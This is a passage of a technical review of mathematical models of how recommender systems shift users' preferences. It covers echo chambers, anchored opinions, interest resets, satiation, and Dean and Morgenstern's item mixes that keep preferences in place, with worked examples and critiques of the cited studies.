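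Kalimeris and colleagues support their choice of drift function by citing a similar function from opinion dynamics, in *When Pull Turns to Shove* (Sabin-Miller and Abrams, 2020). In that model, a person moves towards a political message close to their own position and away from one that is too distant. The curve for this reaction also rises and then falls, but it depends on the distance between person and message, not on a predicted score, and it changes sign beyond a certain distance. Positions also stay between −1 and 1, and the model has stable stationary points. For example, if everyone sees the same message at 0.25 and repulsion begins at a distance of 1, everyone who starts between −0.75 and 1 converges to 0.25. The similarity between the curves therefore does not support the instability result.

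### Simulations

Kalimeris and colleagues ran the model on four catalogues, mostly with 15 features per item. Two were synthetic, with 100,000 items each. In the first, all features are spread evenly between −1 and 1. In the second, 1% of the items have every feature above 0.8 and represent problematic content. The other two used vectors fitted to real ratings of 10,208 films from MovieLens and 982 songs from Yahoo, each for the 50 users with the most ratings. The simulations lasted 200 steps on the synthetic catalogues and 750 on the others.

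In all four, ‖θ‖ kept growing. The average probability of liking an item rose towards 1 among items with positive scores and fell towards 0 among the rest. Recommendations also concentrated on the 5% of items most similar to the starting estimate, so an echo chamber and a filter bubble formed together. These changes happened faster for users with a higher sensitivity γ, which ranged from 0.2 to 0.8.

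Raising the sharpness κ from 0.5 to 2 made recommendations concentrate faster on items the user already liked. With the higher κ, ‖θ‖ grew more slowly on the synthetic catalogues but faster on the film and song data. The slower growth is probably due to the shape of the drift function, because a sharp recommender mostly shows items with high scores, and at high scores there is little drift left to learn from. This does not explain why ‖θ‖ grew faster on the real catalogues.

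When the simulated users responded randomly to 30 items per step, ‖θ‖ still grew, but the narrowing of recommendations was less evident. How it progressed varied greatly with the starting estimate.

In another set of runs, where users' initial estimates favoured the rare, problematic items, Kalimeris and colleagues reduced the share of these items in the catalogue from 1% to as little as 0.1%. The probability of recommending them still kept rising, because liking ordinary items with similar features moved θ towards the rare ones. Removing most of a type of content may therefore not keep the rest from users inclined towards it.

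The film and song ratings supplied only the item vectors and the starting estimates. The drift formula generated every later response, so these simulations show what the assumptions imply for realistic catalogues but do not test whether people's preferences drift.

### Slower learning as a remedy

In further simulations, Kalimeris and colleagues reduced the learning rate over time and found that the growth of θ and the narrowing of recommendations slowed. They compared a constant rate of 1 with two schedules that lower it every 20 steps, to 1/(1 + k) or 1/(1 + √k) after k reductions. Over 200 steps, the rates add up to 200 for the constant schedule, about 59 for the first declining one and about 80 for the second. As long as the steps are small, a lower rate moves θ along nearly the same path more slowly. The rates in both declining schedules also sum to infinity if continued forever, so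 by the argument above they only delay unbounded growth.

A fourth schedule gives each entry of θ its own rate, inversely proportional to that entry, so larger entries change more slowly. Lemma 2 assumes a single positive rate and does not cover this case.

Slower learning helps in this model partly because the user's preferences depend on θ. If the recommender stops updating, the user stops changing too, even if the same video appears a thousand more times. In the model of Jiang and colleagues, by contrast, showing an item changes the user's interest. If real viewers are influenced by what they watch, a recommender that learns slowly but keeps showing the same kind of video would still change their preferences.

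### The Facebook experiment

Kalimeris and colleagues could not change the learning rate of a system in production, so they tested a different intervention in Facebook's video recommender. They targeted videos with borderline nudity, which the platform's rules permit, and used a classifier to estimate how likely each video was to contain it. Users qualified for the intervention if such videos made up more than 25% of what they saw, averaged over a week. The intervention multiplied the scores of these videos by 0.1 in later sessions. The experiment ran for three weeks, with about 37,000 users each in the treatment and control groups.

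At the start, both groups saw about the same amount of this content. The treatment group then saw progressively less than the control group, and the difference was statistically significant. The treatment group's overall interaction with content, such as likes and comments, rose by up to 2%. Kalimeris and colleagues conclude that such echo chambers can create a negative experience and that reducing them can benefit users.

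The experiment shows that demotion reduces exposure, which is nearly guaranteed when a score is multiplied by 0.1. It does not show whether anyone's interest in the videos changed. Fading interest could explain the widening gap between the groups, but fewer showings also produce fewer clicks, which lead the recommender to lower its estimate even for a viewer whose tastes are fixed. Restoring the original scores after three weeks and comparing how often each group clicks when it sees the same videos could separate the two explanations.

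The rise in interaction does not measure preference either. Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues (2024), in *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking*, quote Mark Zuckerberg's observation that people engage more with content close to the limit of what is allowed, even when they later say they dislike it. They also report that the effects of ranking changes can reverse over time. When YouTube demoted videos classified as trashy or tabloid-style, watch time was down 0.5% after three weeks, but within three months it had recovered and risen above that of a comparison group. Facebook found the reverse when it removed some quality criteria from the ranking for some users, who were more active after one month but less active after two years. Three weeks may be too short to establish even the direction of the long-run effect on engagement.

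Experiments with other kinds of content have found that reducing exposure lowers engagement. In *Toxic Content and User Engagement on Social Media*, Beknazar-Yuzbashev, Jiménez-Durán and colleagues used a browser extension to hide toxic posts on Facebook, Twitter and YouTube for six weeks. According to ProMarket's *How Toxic Content Drives User Engagement on Social Media* (2025), 742 users had agreed to install it. Time spent and advertising views both fell. In a study of 8 million users, Kalra (2025) replaced the ranked feed with random posts on an Indian video platform. Exposure to toxic posts fell by 27% and overall use by 35%, yet the treated users shared a larger proportion of the toxic posts they saw. Users may therefore see less of a kind of content without losing interest in it.

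## What keeps preferences from running to an extreme?

In models where every click strengthens the interest behind it, nothing pulls that interest back, however strong it becomes. Other models include negative feedback, which pulls a preference back more strongly the further it has moved. This feedback can come from attachment to an initial opinion, occasional losses of interest, or boredom. Each can keep a preference within limits, though it may still end up far from where it began. Boredom can also keep a preference moving in cycles.

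### An opinion anchored to its starting point

Rossi, Polderman and Frasca (2018), in *The closed loop between opinion formation and personalised recommendations*, model one reader who follows a single issue on a news site. Some later papers date this work to 2021, and the journal *IEEE Transactions on Control of Network Systems* published it in 2022. The reader's opinion p lies between −1 and 1, and every article has a position q of either −1 or +1. The opinion changes by

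p(t+1) = α p₀ + β p(t) + γ q(t),

where p₀ is the initial opinion, which the paper calls the prejudice. The weights α, β and γ are not negative and sum to 1. They stand for the influence of the prejudice, the current opinion and the new article (α and γ had other meanings in the models above). The reader clicks with probability (1 + p·q)/2, so a reader at 0.3 clicks 65% of the +1 articles and 35% of the −1 articles.

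The recommender's estimate θ consists of two numbers, the share of +1 articles the reader has clicked so far and the same share for −1 articles. The recommender shows an article from the side with the higher share with probability 1 − ε and from the other side with probability ε. A small ε means little exploration, like a high κ in the softmax rule. The recommender starts by showing one article from each side, in random order.

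Rossi and colleagues assume that a headline is enough to influence someone, so every article on the screen moves the reader's opinion, whether or not the reader clicks on it. The reader's preference for articles they agree with can then affect their opinion only through their clicks, which the recommender uses to choose what to show. Rossi and colleagues argue that the assumption is cautious, because a reader influenced only by the articles they open would become even more biased.

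The anchor α p₀ comes from the Friedkin–Johnsen model of 1990, which extends the French–DeGroot model by keeping people partly attached to their initial opinions. According to *Modelling the Closed Loop Dynamics Between a Social Media Recommender System*, extensive empirical work supports the Friedkin–Johnsen model. But the model describes how people influence one another, so this evidence does not necessarily apply to how a recommender influences people.

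To find where the opinion goes in the long run, suppose that the +1 side keeps the lead. The average article is then (1 − ε) − ε = 1 − 2ε, and the average opinion p̄ follows

p̄(t+1) = β p̄(t) + α p₀ + γ(1 − 2ε).

This is the linear map from the first section with a slope of β, so it is a contraction whenever β is below 1. Setting p̄(t+1) equal to p̄(t) and replacing 1 − β with α + γ gives the long-run average. The same steps with an average article of −(1 − 2ε) give the result when the −1 side leads:

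p̄₊ = (α p₀ + γ(1 − 2ε)) / (α + γ)

p̄₋ = (α p₀ − γ(1 − 2ε)) / (α + γ)

In one of the paper's examples, α = γ = 0.15, β = 0.70, p₀ = 0.3 and ε = 0.05. Then α p₀ = 0.045 and γ(1 − 2ε) = 0.135, so the two possible averages are 0.18/0.3 = 0.6 and −0.09/0.3 = −0.3. The same reader can end up twice as favourable as p₀ or equally far on the opposite side.

Each value is a conditional average that holds while one side keeps the lead. An average over all readers would lie between the two and describe hardly anyone. Each reader's opinion also keeps fluctuating. It approaches 0.65 during an unbroken run of +1 articles, but about one article in twenty comes from the other side, and a single one lowers the opinion from 0.65 to 0.35. The next three +1 articles raise it to 0.44, 0.50 and 0.55. Over the long run, the opinion has a standard deviation of about 0.09 around 0.6.

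p̄₊ is a weighted mean of the initial opinion and the average article, with weights α/(α + γ) and γ/(α + γ). With ε = 0.05 and no anchor (α = 0), the average opinion under a +1 lead would be 0.9 for every reader. The averaging rule alone therefore keeps the opinion between −1 and 1. The anchor stops the opinion part of the way to the average article but doesn't return it to its initial value. For the same ε, a lasting +1 lead still makes every reader who starts between 0 and 0.9 more extreme.

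Mollabagher and Naghizadeh (2025) use the same anchor in *The Feedback Loop Between Recommendation Systems and Reactive Users*. They obtain the same weighted mean for a user who is always shown the same recommendation and always clicks on it. In their model, users who stop clicking drift back to their initial opinion.

In both models the anchor is fixed. If it followed the opinion, even very slowly, it would equal the average opinion once both settled. The equation would then reduce to γ p̄ = γ(1 − 2ε), so the reader in the example would eventually average 0.9, as if there were no anchor. A slowly moving anchor would only delay the drift. Whether the models describe people over years depends on whether their initial opinions keep influencing them for that long.

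### Two outcomes for the same reader

A lead lasts only if the clicks keep confirming it. While the +1 side leads, the reader clicks a share (1 + p̄₊)/2 of the +1 articles and (1 − p̄₊)/2 of the −1 articles in the long run. The difference is p̄₊, so the +1 side keeps its lead if p̄₊ is positive, which means α p₀ > −γ(1 − 2ε). In the same way, the −1 side keeps its lead if p̄₋ is negative, or α p₀ < γ(1 − 2ε). Rossi and colleagues combine the two conditions. Both outcomes can sustain themselves when

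α |p₀| < γ(1 − 2ε).

A reader with a stronger prejudice can only end up on the side where they started. In the example, 0.045 is less than 0.135, so both outcomes are possible. The paper also tests α = 0.20, γ = 0.10 and ε = 0.05, which put the dividing lines at initial opinions of −0.45 and 0.45. It reports a close match with 1,000 simulations of 5,000 steps for each initial opinion. The simulations support the condition but don't prove it, and a later presentation by Rossi and colleagues lists justifying the analysis's assumptions as an open problem.

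Chance determines which of the two outcomes occurs, mostly early on. For the reader at 0.3, after the first two articles, the +1 side has a 41% chance of leading and the −1 side has a 13% chance; otherwise they tie. An early lead can still reverse, as it did for one simulated reader in the paper who saw mostly −1 articles at first and mostly +1 articles later. But the click shares average over the whole history, so each new click changes them less and a lead becomes harder to reverse.

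If the −1 side wins, the recommender also does worse, with its reader clicking 63.5% of all articles instead of the 77% in the other outcome. Occasional exploration does not reveal this, because a reader whose opinion averages −0.3 clicks only 35% of the +1 articles, and the recommender correctly rates −1 articles as the better choice for now. The +1 articles would become the better choice only if the recommender showed them for long enough to change the reader's opinion.

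More exploration can remove the unfavourable outcome. With α = γ and p₀ = 0.3, the condition for that outcome becomes 0.3 < 1 − 2ε, which fails once ε reaches 0.35. Exploration helps here because it can reveal the user's anchor. It could not stabilise the model of Kalimeris and colleagues, in which the user has no opinion apart from the recommender's estimate.

### The cost in clicks

Exploration also reduces clicks. If the +1 side leads, the share of all articles that the reader clicks is

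(1 − ε)(1 + p̄₊)/2 + ε(1 − p̄₊)/2 = ½ + ½(1 − 2ε) p̄₊.

The corresponding formula for a −1 lead is ½ − ½(1 − 2ε) p̄₋. For the reader in the example, they give these values:

| ε | Average opinion, +1 leads | Clicks | Average opinion, −1 leads | Clicks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.60 | 77.0% | −0.30 | 63.5% |
| 0.25 | 0.40 | 60.0% | −0.10 | 52.5% |
| 0.40 | 0.25 | 52.5% | cannot last | – |
| 0.50 | 0.15 | 50.0% | 0.15 | 50.0% |

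In the last row the recommender picks sides at random, so it makes no difference which one leads. Rossi and colleagues use this case as the baseline. They call the difference in average opinion from it the opinion distortion, D, and the difference in clicks the click-through rate gain, G. Here D is 0.45 for a +1 lead with ε = 0.05, and G is 27 percentage points. Eliminating ε from the two formulas gives

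G = ½ (α/γ) p₀ D + ½ ((α + γ)/γ) D².

The recommender's setting, ε, no longer appears in this relation. For a given reader, ε only selects a point on the curve, and the site cannot get more clicks without more distortion. Because of the squared term, the first reductions in distortion lose the most clicks. Raising ε from 0.05 to 0.25 lowers D from 0.45 to 0.25 and loses 17 of the 27 points. For a neutral reader (p₀ = 0), halving the distortion loses three quarters of the gain.

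Only half of the 27-point gain in clicks comes from changing the reader's opinion. The other half comes from matching articles to the existing opinion, since a reader whose opinion stayed fixed at 0.3 would click 63.5% of the articles under the same rule with ε = 0.05. The curve applies only to this family of recommenders. A design that varied ε over time, or offered articles with intermediate positions, could have a different trade-off.

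In simulations with 116 combinations of the three weights, a larger weight on the reader's prejudice, which acts as an anchor, made it easier for the recommender to identify the better side but lowered the number of clicks it could get. Rossi and colleagues describe the model as conceptual and hard to validate, because real platforms are far more complex and good data on the whole loop are scarce.

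### Noise does not stop the growth, but resets do

An anchor pulls on an interest a little at every step, but an interest may also grow undisturbed for a long time and then suddenly disappear. In *Existence conditions for hidden feedback loops in online recommender systems*, Khritankov and Pilkevich (2021) add first noise and then resets of this kind to the model of Jiang and colleagues. In their version, all increments are positive and drawn between 0 and 0.01.

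The noise represents passing moods. At each showing, the user clicks according to p + ω, where ω is a random number drawn uniformly between −w and w. Khritankov and Pilkevich state that interest still grows without bound for every w, provided that the recommender eventually shows the same items forever. Unbiased noise makes clicks less predictable but doesn't change the direction in which they move interest on average. At an interest of 1, for example, the average click rate falls from 73% without noise to 65% for w = 3 and 55% for w = 10. The expected rise per showing shrinks from 46% of the increment to 30% and 10% but stays positive. In their simulations of Thompson sampling over 2,000 steps, interest grew at every noise level up to w = 10, though more slowly as w increased.

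At each step, the user's interest resets with probability q̂. It keeps a share s of its current value, and the rest comes from a new random draw between −1 and 1. If s = 0, none of the old value remains. Khritankov and Pilkevich mention several possible causes: the user may have satisfied the interest, found a competing one or changed plans for reasons outside the platform, or the item may have disappeared.

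The expected interest now has a limit. Let δ̄ = 0.005 be the average increment, and suppose that the user clicks at every showing, which gives the fastest possible growth. Since a fresh draw is zero on average, a reset removes a share 1 − s of the interest on average. With r = (1 − s)q̂, the expected interest at rest satisfies

p̄ = (1 − r)(p̄ + δ̄), so p̄ = δ̄(1/r − 1).

The paper's upper bound on interest is about 0.5 when complete resets happen once every 100 steps on average, and a user with that much interest clicks 62% of the time. With resets once every 1,000 steps, the bound is about 5, so rare resets still limit interest, but the limit is high enough that a user who reached it would click almost every time. If resets returned a user to a fixed positive interest instead of a new random value around zero, the bound would rise by that amount.

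Under this rule, the interest climbs and falls irregularly, so it has no stationary point. Long stretches without a reset still occur, so an item on constant display can remain weakly degenerate, meaning that interest in it eventually passes every level. But the interest keeps coming back from these extremes, which rules out strong degeneracy. This removes the need for an ever-growing pool of items, the only remedy in the original model.

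In simulations of 5,000 steps, the bound held for all four recommenders that Khritankov and Pilkevich tested, including two that never settled on a constant set of items. Whether the bound matters in practice depends on q̂ and s, which they did not estimate from real behaviour.

### When boredom leads to a level and when to a cycle

Anchors and resets have the same average effect, which one equation can describe:

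p(t+1) = p(t) + a − k·p(t−d).

Each turn adds a constant push a and subtracts a share k of the preference as it was d turns ago. The only stationary point is p = a/k. Without a delay (d = 0), this is the linear map again, with slope 1 − k. The preference approaches the stationary point steadily if k is below 1, and overshoots but still converges if k is between 1 and 2. At k = 2 it alternates between two values forever. In the anchored opinion, k is α + γ, or 0.3 in the example, and in the reset model it is r. Neither exceeds 1, so the average settles.

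A delay lets a much weaker pull produce cycles, because the pull responds to an earlier preference that has since changed. With a delay of one turn, a lasting cycle appears at k = 1. With a delay of ten turns, it appears at about k = 0.15, and each cycle takes 42 turns. With the same ten-turn delay, the preference would settle at k = 0.1, while at k = 0.2 the swings would widen until something else, such as the end of the scale, limited them.

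Liu, Kılınç-Karzan and colleagues (2020), in *Rebounding Bandits for Modeling Satiation Effects*, describe boredom without such a delay. Each item has a fixed basic appeal b and a satiation level S, which follows

S(t+1) = ρ(S(t) + u(t)),

where u is 1 if the recommender shows the item and 0 otherwise. The retention factor ρ, between 0 and 1, determines how slowly satiation fades. The user's enjoyment is b − λS, where λ measures how much satiation spoils the item. The full model adds random noise to S.

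Suppose b = 3, λ = 3 and ρ = 0.5, as in one of the paper's illustrations. If the recommender shows the item at every turn, S settles at ρ/(1 − ρ) = 1 and the user's enjoyment settles at 0. If it shows the item every second turn, enjoyment settles at 2 per showing, and if every third turn, at 2.57.

A recommender that picks the most enjoyable item at each turn produces a cycle. If K items have the same b, λ and ρ, and there is no noise, it shows them in strict rotation (Lemma 1, 2020). No other sequence gives more total enjoyment over any number of turns (Theorem 1, 2020). The cycle comes from the recommender switching between items, since satiation alone would settle. The user's momentary enjoyment rises and falls while their lasting taste b stays the same, so a platform that inferred taste from each click could mistake temporary boredom for a loss of interest.

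When items differ, choosing the best one at each turn can be a mistake. For example, suppose there is time for three songs, and a favourite song has an appeal of 1.75 and another has an appeal of 1, with ρ = 0.5 and λ = 1. The greedy choice is to play the favourite twice, for 1.75 and 1.25, and then either song for 1, for a total of 4. Playing the other song in between lets the favourite recover and gives 1.75 + 1 + 1.5 = 4.25. Liu and colleagues also study recommenders that plan several turns ahead and an algorithm that first estimates the satiation parameters by playing each item repeatedly.

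### Boredom together with other psychological effects

*Towards Psychologically-Grounded Dynamic Preference Models* (Curmei, Haupt and colleagues, 2022) builds update rules from three known psychological effects. Under mere exposure, people come to like what they see often, so p moves towards q as in the averaging rule. Under hedonic adaptation, feelings return to a baseline, so p moves towards a fixed vector whatever the recommender shows. Under operant conditioning, p moves towards q if the item was better than expected and towards −q if it was worse, where the expectation is a weighted average of earlier ratings. The printed formula for the surprise has the opposite sign from the explanation in the text.

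Curmei and colleagues (2022, Proposition 4.1) show that any mixture of the three rules keeps p bounded for every sequence of recommendations, provided the weights sum to at most 1. They consider unbounded interest implausible and criticise earlier models that predict it. They also object to letting the recommender's estimate act directly on the true preference, as Kalimeris and colleagues do.

Psychological experiments show that repetition can make people like something more or less. In one, each additional showing of an invented product raised its rating by 0.2 points on a 7-point scale, but by only 0.03 when the showing drew attention to the product's unfamiliarity. In another, enjoyment of a song fell by 15 points on a 100-point scale between ten seconds and one minute into it. Three 15-second viewings lowered people's happiness with paintings by about 12 points. These measurements cover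 seconds or minutes, so they are weak evidence of how strong either effect is after months on a platform.

A return to old tastes limits drift only if it is strong relative to the pull of the content. In simulations that combined mere exposure at a rate of 0.1 with adaptation at 0.01, the baseline biased the path of the preferences but did not dominate it. This follows from the formula for the anchored opinion, which puts the preference 0.1/0.11 = 91% of the way from the baseline to the item if the recommender always shows the same item.

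Operant conditioning produced oscillations through a delay like the one in the equation above. At first, the recommended item is better than expected, so the user's liking for it grows and the recommender keeps showing it. The user's expectations rise to match, and soon a rating falls slightly below them. Liking then drops faster than the expectation, which still reflects earlier good ratings, so each showing disappoints more than the last. The user ends up with almost no interest in anything until expectations have dropped far enough for another item to exceed them. A higher sharpness κ made the swings larger and more frequent, and a shorter memory for past ratings also made them more frequent.

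Curmei and colleagues found no report of such oscillations in the psychological literature. They suggest that the rule may be wrong, or that personalised recommendation is a kind of repeated stimulus that psychologists have not yet studied. Data from a working platform could show which explanation is right, but their study uses only simulations.

A recommender can still steer a user's preferences when they are bounded. In a simulation with mere exposure, Curmei and colleagues altered the softmax rule to recommend only items in the direction the estimated preference had just moved. This moved the user around the space of items faster. It also produced higher ratings and more varied consumption than ordinary softmax, although softmax gives the best possible combination of the two for a user with fixed tastes. A platform that tracked only engagement and diversity would count the change as an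 improvement.

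## Can a recommender leave a person's preferences where they are?

An anchor or a baseline pulls a preference back towards its starting point. Dean and Morgenstern (2022) model users who have neither, so only the recommender's choice of items can keep their preferences in place. A suitable random mix of items can do this if the catalogue contains the right ones, but repeating the item that suits a user best does not.

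### Repeating one item

In this model, p and every q are vectors of length 1, so a user's preferences amount to a direction. The affinity p·q is the cosine of the angle between user and item. It is 1 when they point the same way, 0 at a right angle and −1 when they are opposite. After the user consumes q, the preferences change in two steps:

p̃ = p(t) + η (p(t)·q) q, then p(t+1) = p̃ / ‖p̃‖.

The positive number η sets how strongly one item affects the user's preferences. The update is a form of biased assimilation, in which a liked item adds some of q to the preferences and a disliked item subtracts some. The second step rescales the preference vector to length 1, so the model cannot represent someone who loses interest in everything.

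Suppose that the recommender shows the same item at every turn, and let φ be the angle between p and q. Each showing multiplies the part of p along q by 1 + η and leaves the part at right angles to q alone. It therefore divides the tangent of the angle by 1 + η:

tan φ(t) = tan φ(0) / (1 + η)ᵗ.

Proposition 1 (2022) expresses this through (p·q)⁻² − 1, which equals tan² φ and shrinks by the factor (1 + η)^(−2t). The printed proposition gives the exponent as −t, which would double the convergence time, but the proof gives −2t. With η = 0.1, a user who starts 60° away from the item moves as follows.

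| Showings | Angle to the item | Affinity |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60° | 0.50 |
| 5 | 47° | 0.68 |
| 10 | 34° | 0.83 |
| 20 | 14° | 0.97 |
| 40 | 2° | 0.999 |

A user who starts at 120° moves away from the item at the same rate and ends at −q. Both q and −q are asymptotically stable, and their basins of attraction are the two halves of the sphere. A user at exactly 90° has no affinity for the item and does not move, but any shift to either side, however small, makes the user drift to q or −q.

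Dean and Morgenstern also consider users who become less sensitive over time, with a step size of η/(t + s) instead of η. Such a user resembles someone whose taste is an average of everything they have consumed. These step sizes also sum to infinity, so the user still ends up at q or −q.

### High ratings and mode collapse

If the goal is high affinity for the items shown, the best possible reward is 1 per turn. In the run above, the regret is about 4.5, however long the run continues. Proposition 3 (2022) gives a general upper limit on the regret for a user who likes the item at the start. In its proof, this limit is tan² φ(0) × (η + 1)²/(η² + 2η), or about 17 here. Picking the item closest to the user lowers the limit, but any item the user likes even slightly will eventually earn nearly perfect ratings.

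A recommender therefore needs very little information. One of the paper's algorithms starts with two items, one that the user likes and one that the user dislikes, without being told which is which. It picks one at random, shows it for a while, and adds up the noisy ratings. If the total is negative, it switches permanently to the other item. Its expected regret grows only with the logarithm of the number of turns. A wrong first choice adds little regret because the two items point in roughly opposite directions, so showing the disliked item moves the user's preferences towards the liked one.

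The ratings are high because the recommender changes the user. Two people who start on opposite sides of an item, one 20° from it and the other 50°, are 70° apart. After 40 showings of that item with η = 0.1, they are 2° apart. Dean and Morgenstern call this mode collapse. People with the same nearest item lose their differences, even though each gets what looks like a good personal recommendation.

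They distinguish mode collapse, a local loss of variety, from polarisation, the gathering of a whole population at two poles. They add that if there are fewer items than users, the variance across the population will fall, but it can also rise. For example, if four users at −10°, −5°, 5° and 10° can see only items at −40° and 40°, they form two groups 80° apart, so the overall variance rises even though the users within each group become identical.

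To measure how well a recommender preserves a user's initial preferences, p₀, the paper replaces the reward p(t)·q with p(t)·p₀. An item identical to p₀ would give a perfect score, but the catalogue may not have one. Repeating any other item loses at least a constant amount of reward per turn (Proposition 5, 2022). If the closest item is 30° from p₀, repeating it eventually moves the user's preferences 30° from where they started, and the loss approaches 0.13 per turn.

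### A mix of items that pull in different directions

Two items on either side of the user can pull in opposite directions and cancel out. Dean and Morgenstern have the recommender draw its item independently at each turn, choosing item i with probability πᵢ. One can write the push from an item, η(p·q)q, as the matrix qqᵀ applied to p and multiplied by η. The average push is then ηAp, where

A = Σ πᵢ qᵢqᵢᵀ.

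An eigenvector of A is a direction that A stretches without rotating, and its eigenvalue λ is the stretching factor. On average, each turn multiplies the part of p along that direction by 1 + ηλ. The part along the leading eigenvector v₁, the one with the largest eigenvalue, grows fastest. Because p always returns to length 1, the other parts fade and p approaches v₁ or −v₁. The recommender can keep the user in place by choosing the probabilities so that v₁ = p₀.

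For example, let p₀ = (1, 0), and let the catalogue contain two items at +30° and −30°, or (0.87, 0.5) and (0.87, −0.5). If the recommender shows each half the time, the entries off the diagonal of A cancel:

A = [0.75, 0; 0, 0.25].

The leading eigenvector is p₀, with eigenvalue 0.75. A user whose preferences have drifted 10° from p₀ tends to return to it. With η = 0.1 and only the average push, the angle shrinks to 4° in 20 turns.

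With items at +60° and −60°, the two eigenvalues swap, to 0.25 in the direction of p₀ and 0.75 at right angles to it. The same user, who starts 10° from p₀, is 25° away after 20 turns and 87° away after 100. The sideways pulls still cancel at p₀, so it is a stationary point of the average motion, but it is unstable. A user who leans slightly towards the +60° item likes it more, so its pull is stronger. Beyond 30°, the user dislikes the other item, and each showing of it pushes them further away. They end up at 90°, where there is no item. Showing one item more often than the other does not help, because the average push at p₀ is then to one side.

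With this mix, a user who stays at p₀ rates the ±30° items 0.87 on average. Repeating one of them would bring the rating close to 1, so a platform that selects its algorithm by ratings alone would repeat one item.

### Why the steps have to shrink

The average push is zero at p₀, but each item still moves the user. With η = 0.1, the +30° item moves a user at p₀ by 2.3°. Showing the −30° item next brings them back almost exactly, but random draws often produce the same item several times in a row. As Dean and Morgenstern remark, preferences therefore do not converge if η stays constant. The preferences keep fluctuating and have a stationary distribution around p₀. In the example, its standard deviation is roughly 7.5° for η = 0.1 and 2.5° for η = 0.01, according to a calculation that is not in the paper.

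Much of this fluctuation comes from the independent draws. If the recommender strictly alternated the two items, the same user would settle into a small cycle within about 1.2° of p₀. According to the paper, one could compute a schedule that varies over time, but the expressions are too unwieldy. For larger catalogues, random draws are easier to design and analyse.

Exact convergence requires the user's steps to shrink, so that later items can no longer undo the effect of earlier ones. Corollary 6 (2022) applies to steps of η/(t + s) under three conditions, in which λ₁ and λ₂ are the two largest eigenvalues of A.

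- Starting angle: v₁·p₀ ≥ √2/2, so the user starts within 45° of v₁. This is automatic if v₁ = p₀.
- Eigenvalue gap: η ≥ 8/(λ₁ − λ₂). A small gap between the eigenvalues requires a more sensitive user.
- Late start: s ≥ 1 + 2C²η²M² log(2CMTη/δ). Here C is a constant below 175, T is the number of turns and δ is the permitted probability of failure. M is the larger of λ₁ and the greatest distance between A and the matrix qqᵀ of any single item.

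With probability at least 1 − δ, every turn up to T then satisfies

1 − (p(t)·v₁)² ≤ 4e² (s + 2)/(s + 1 + t).

The left-hand side is the squared sine of the angle between p and v₁, so it is zero at −v₁ as well as at v₁. To rule out −v₁, Corollary 7 (2022) also requires every item in the mix to be within 90° of every other item, of v₁ and of p₀. If v₁ = p₀ also holds, the regret against a user who never changes grows only with the logarithm of T.

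### How demanding the constants are

Dean and Morgenstern adapt the theorem from a convergence result for Oja's method, which Huang, Niles-Weed and Ward (2021) proved in *Streaming k-PCA*. Oja's method processes data one observation at a time to find the direction in which the data vary most, a task known as principal component analysis (PCA). Its update has the same form as the update of the user's preferences.

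In the ±30° example, the gap is 0.5 and M is 0.75, so η must be at least 16. For ten billion turns and a failure probability of 5%, s must be about 300 million if C = 175. The constants in the proof multiply to about 172, so calculating C more closely would barely improve the bound. The error on the left-hand side cannot exceed 1, so the bound is uninformative until it drops below 1, after about 8.7 billion recommendations. Guaranteeing that the user is within 10° of p₀ takes more than 300 billion recommendations.

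These conditions also make the user almost impossible to influence. The first step size is 16 divided by 300 million. Showing this user the +30° item a million times in a row would move their preferences by only 1.3°. The theorem therefore guarantees that the mix works for people whose preferences would hardly move over any realistic number of recommendations, whatever the platform did.

Dean and Morgenstern say that one could relax the conditions by accepting a more complicated bound, or have the recommender first repeat one suitable item until the steps are small enough. But with these constants, that first phase could last for hundreds of millions of turns. The stationary distribution for a constant η is better evidence that the mix can help ordinary users, although the mix only keeps their preferences near p₀.

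The two problems also differ in whether the step size can be chosen. In PCA, an engineer chooses it, but this requires knowing the eigenvalue gap in advance. Huang and colleagues call this requirement a serious limitation, and *Streaming PCA* (2026) calls it a drawback because the gap is rarely known. A recommender can calculate the gap because it chooses the mix, but it cannot set η and s, which describe the user's sensitivity.

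### When a suitable mix exists

Dean and Morgenstern (2022, Propositions 8 and 9) give two conditions on the catalogue. The first makes p₀ an eigenvector of A, and the second makes it the leading eigenvector.

The first is the conical-hull condition. Replace every item that the user dislikes by its opposite, since pushing the user away from q has the same effect as pulling them towards −q. Call the results q̄ᵢ. It must then be possible to build p₀ from them with weights that are not negative:

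p₀ = Σ wᵢ q̄ᵢ, with every wᵢ ≥ 0.

Items at 30° and 60° on the same side fail this test because both pull the user in the same direction. They would pass the condition in the Dean and Morgenstern conference poster, which requires only that p₀ lie in the span of the liked items. That condition is too weak because a span allows negative weights.

The recommender should show each item with probability πᵢ proportional to wᵢ/|qᵢ·p₀|. For items at +10° and −40°, the weights are about 0.84 and 0.23, so the recommender should show the nearer item 74% of the time. The nearer item needs more showings because each one pulls the preference sideways less.

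The second is the dominance condition. It holds if no eigenvalue of A is larger than that of p₀, which is the average of (q·p₀)² over the mix. A sufficient condition from the paper is that, for every item i with a positive weight,

wᵢ Σⱼ |qᵢ·qⱼ| ≤ |qᵢ·p₀|,

where the sum runs over all items with positive weights, including i itself. For the ±30° items, both sides are 0.87. For the ±60° items, the left side is 1.5 and the right side is 0.5.

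A simpler test is whether all the items in the mix are within 45° of p₀. If they are, the eigenvalue of p₀ is at least 0.5, and no other can exceed it because the eigenvalues of A always sum to 1 when every item has length 1, as here. Two items are therefore enough if they lie on opposite sides of p₀, each less than 45° from it.

With more attributes, the items can be further from the user, provided that they surround the user evenly. In d dimensions, an even arrangement at angle θ gives p₀ the eigenvalue cos² θ and divides the remaining sin² θ equally among the other d − 1 directions. The dominance condition holds for angles up to 55° in three dimensions and 77° in twenty. A real catalogue is unlikely to be so evenly spread. Someone with unusual tastes may have many items on one side and none on the other, in which case no mix of items can keep their preferences where they are.

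Checking both conditions is a convex optimisation problem, which standard software can solve efficiently. The paper also shows how to find the mix with the largest eigenvalue gap, which returns a user to p₀ fastest. If no mix has p₀ as its leading eigenvector, the recommender can aim for a nearby direction v₁. The guaranteed loss then grows by up to ‖v₁ − p₀‖ per turn.

### Measuring a preference that the measurement changes

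The recommender needs p₀ to design the mix, but it receives only ratings, and every item it shows to get a rating changes the user's preferences. For example, let p₀ = (0.8, 0.6) and η = 0.1. The recommender shows the item (1, 0) and receives a rating of 0.8. This shifts the preferences to about (0.826, 0.563), so the item (0, 1) then gets a rating of about 0.563 instead of 0.6.

The recommender can correct for this if it knows the rule by which preferences change. Dean and Morgenstern (2022) treat the sequence of ratings as a function of the starting preference p₀. They prove that this function is locally invertible if the items shown span the space (Proposition 10), so no other starting preference close to p₀ would have produced the same ratings.

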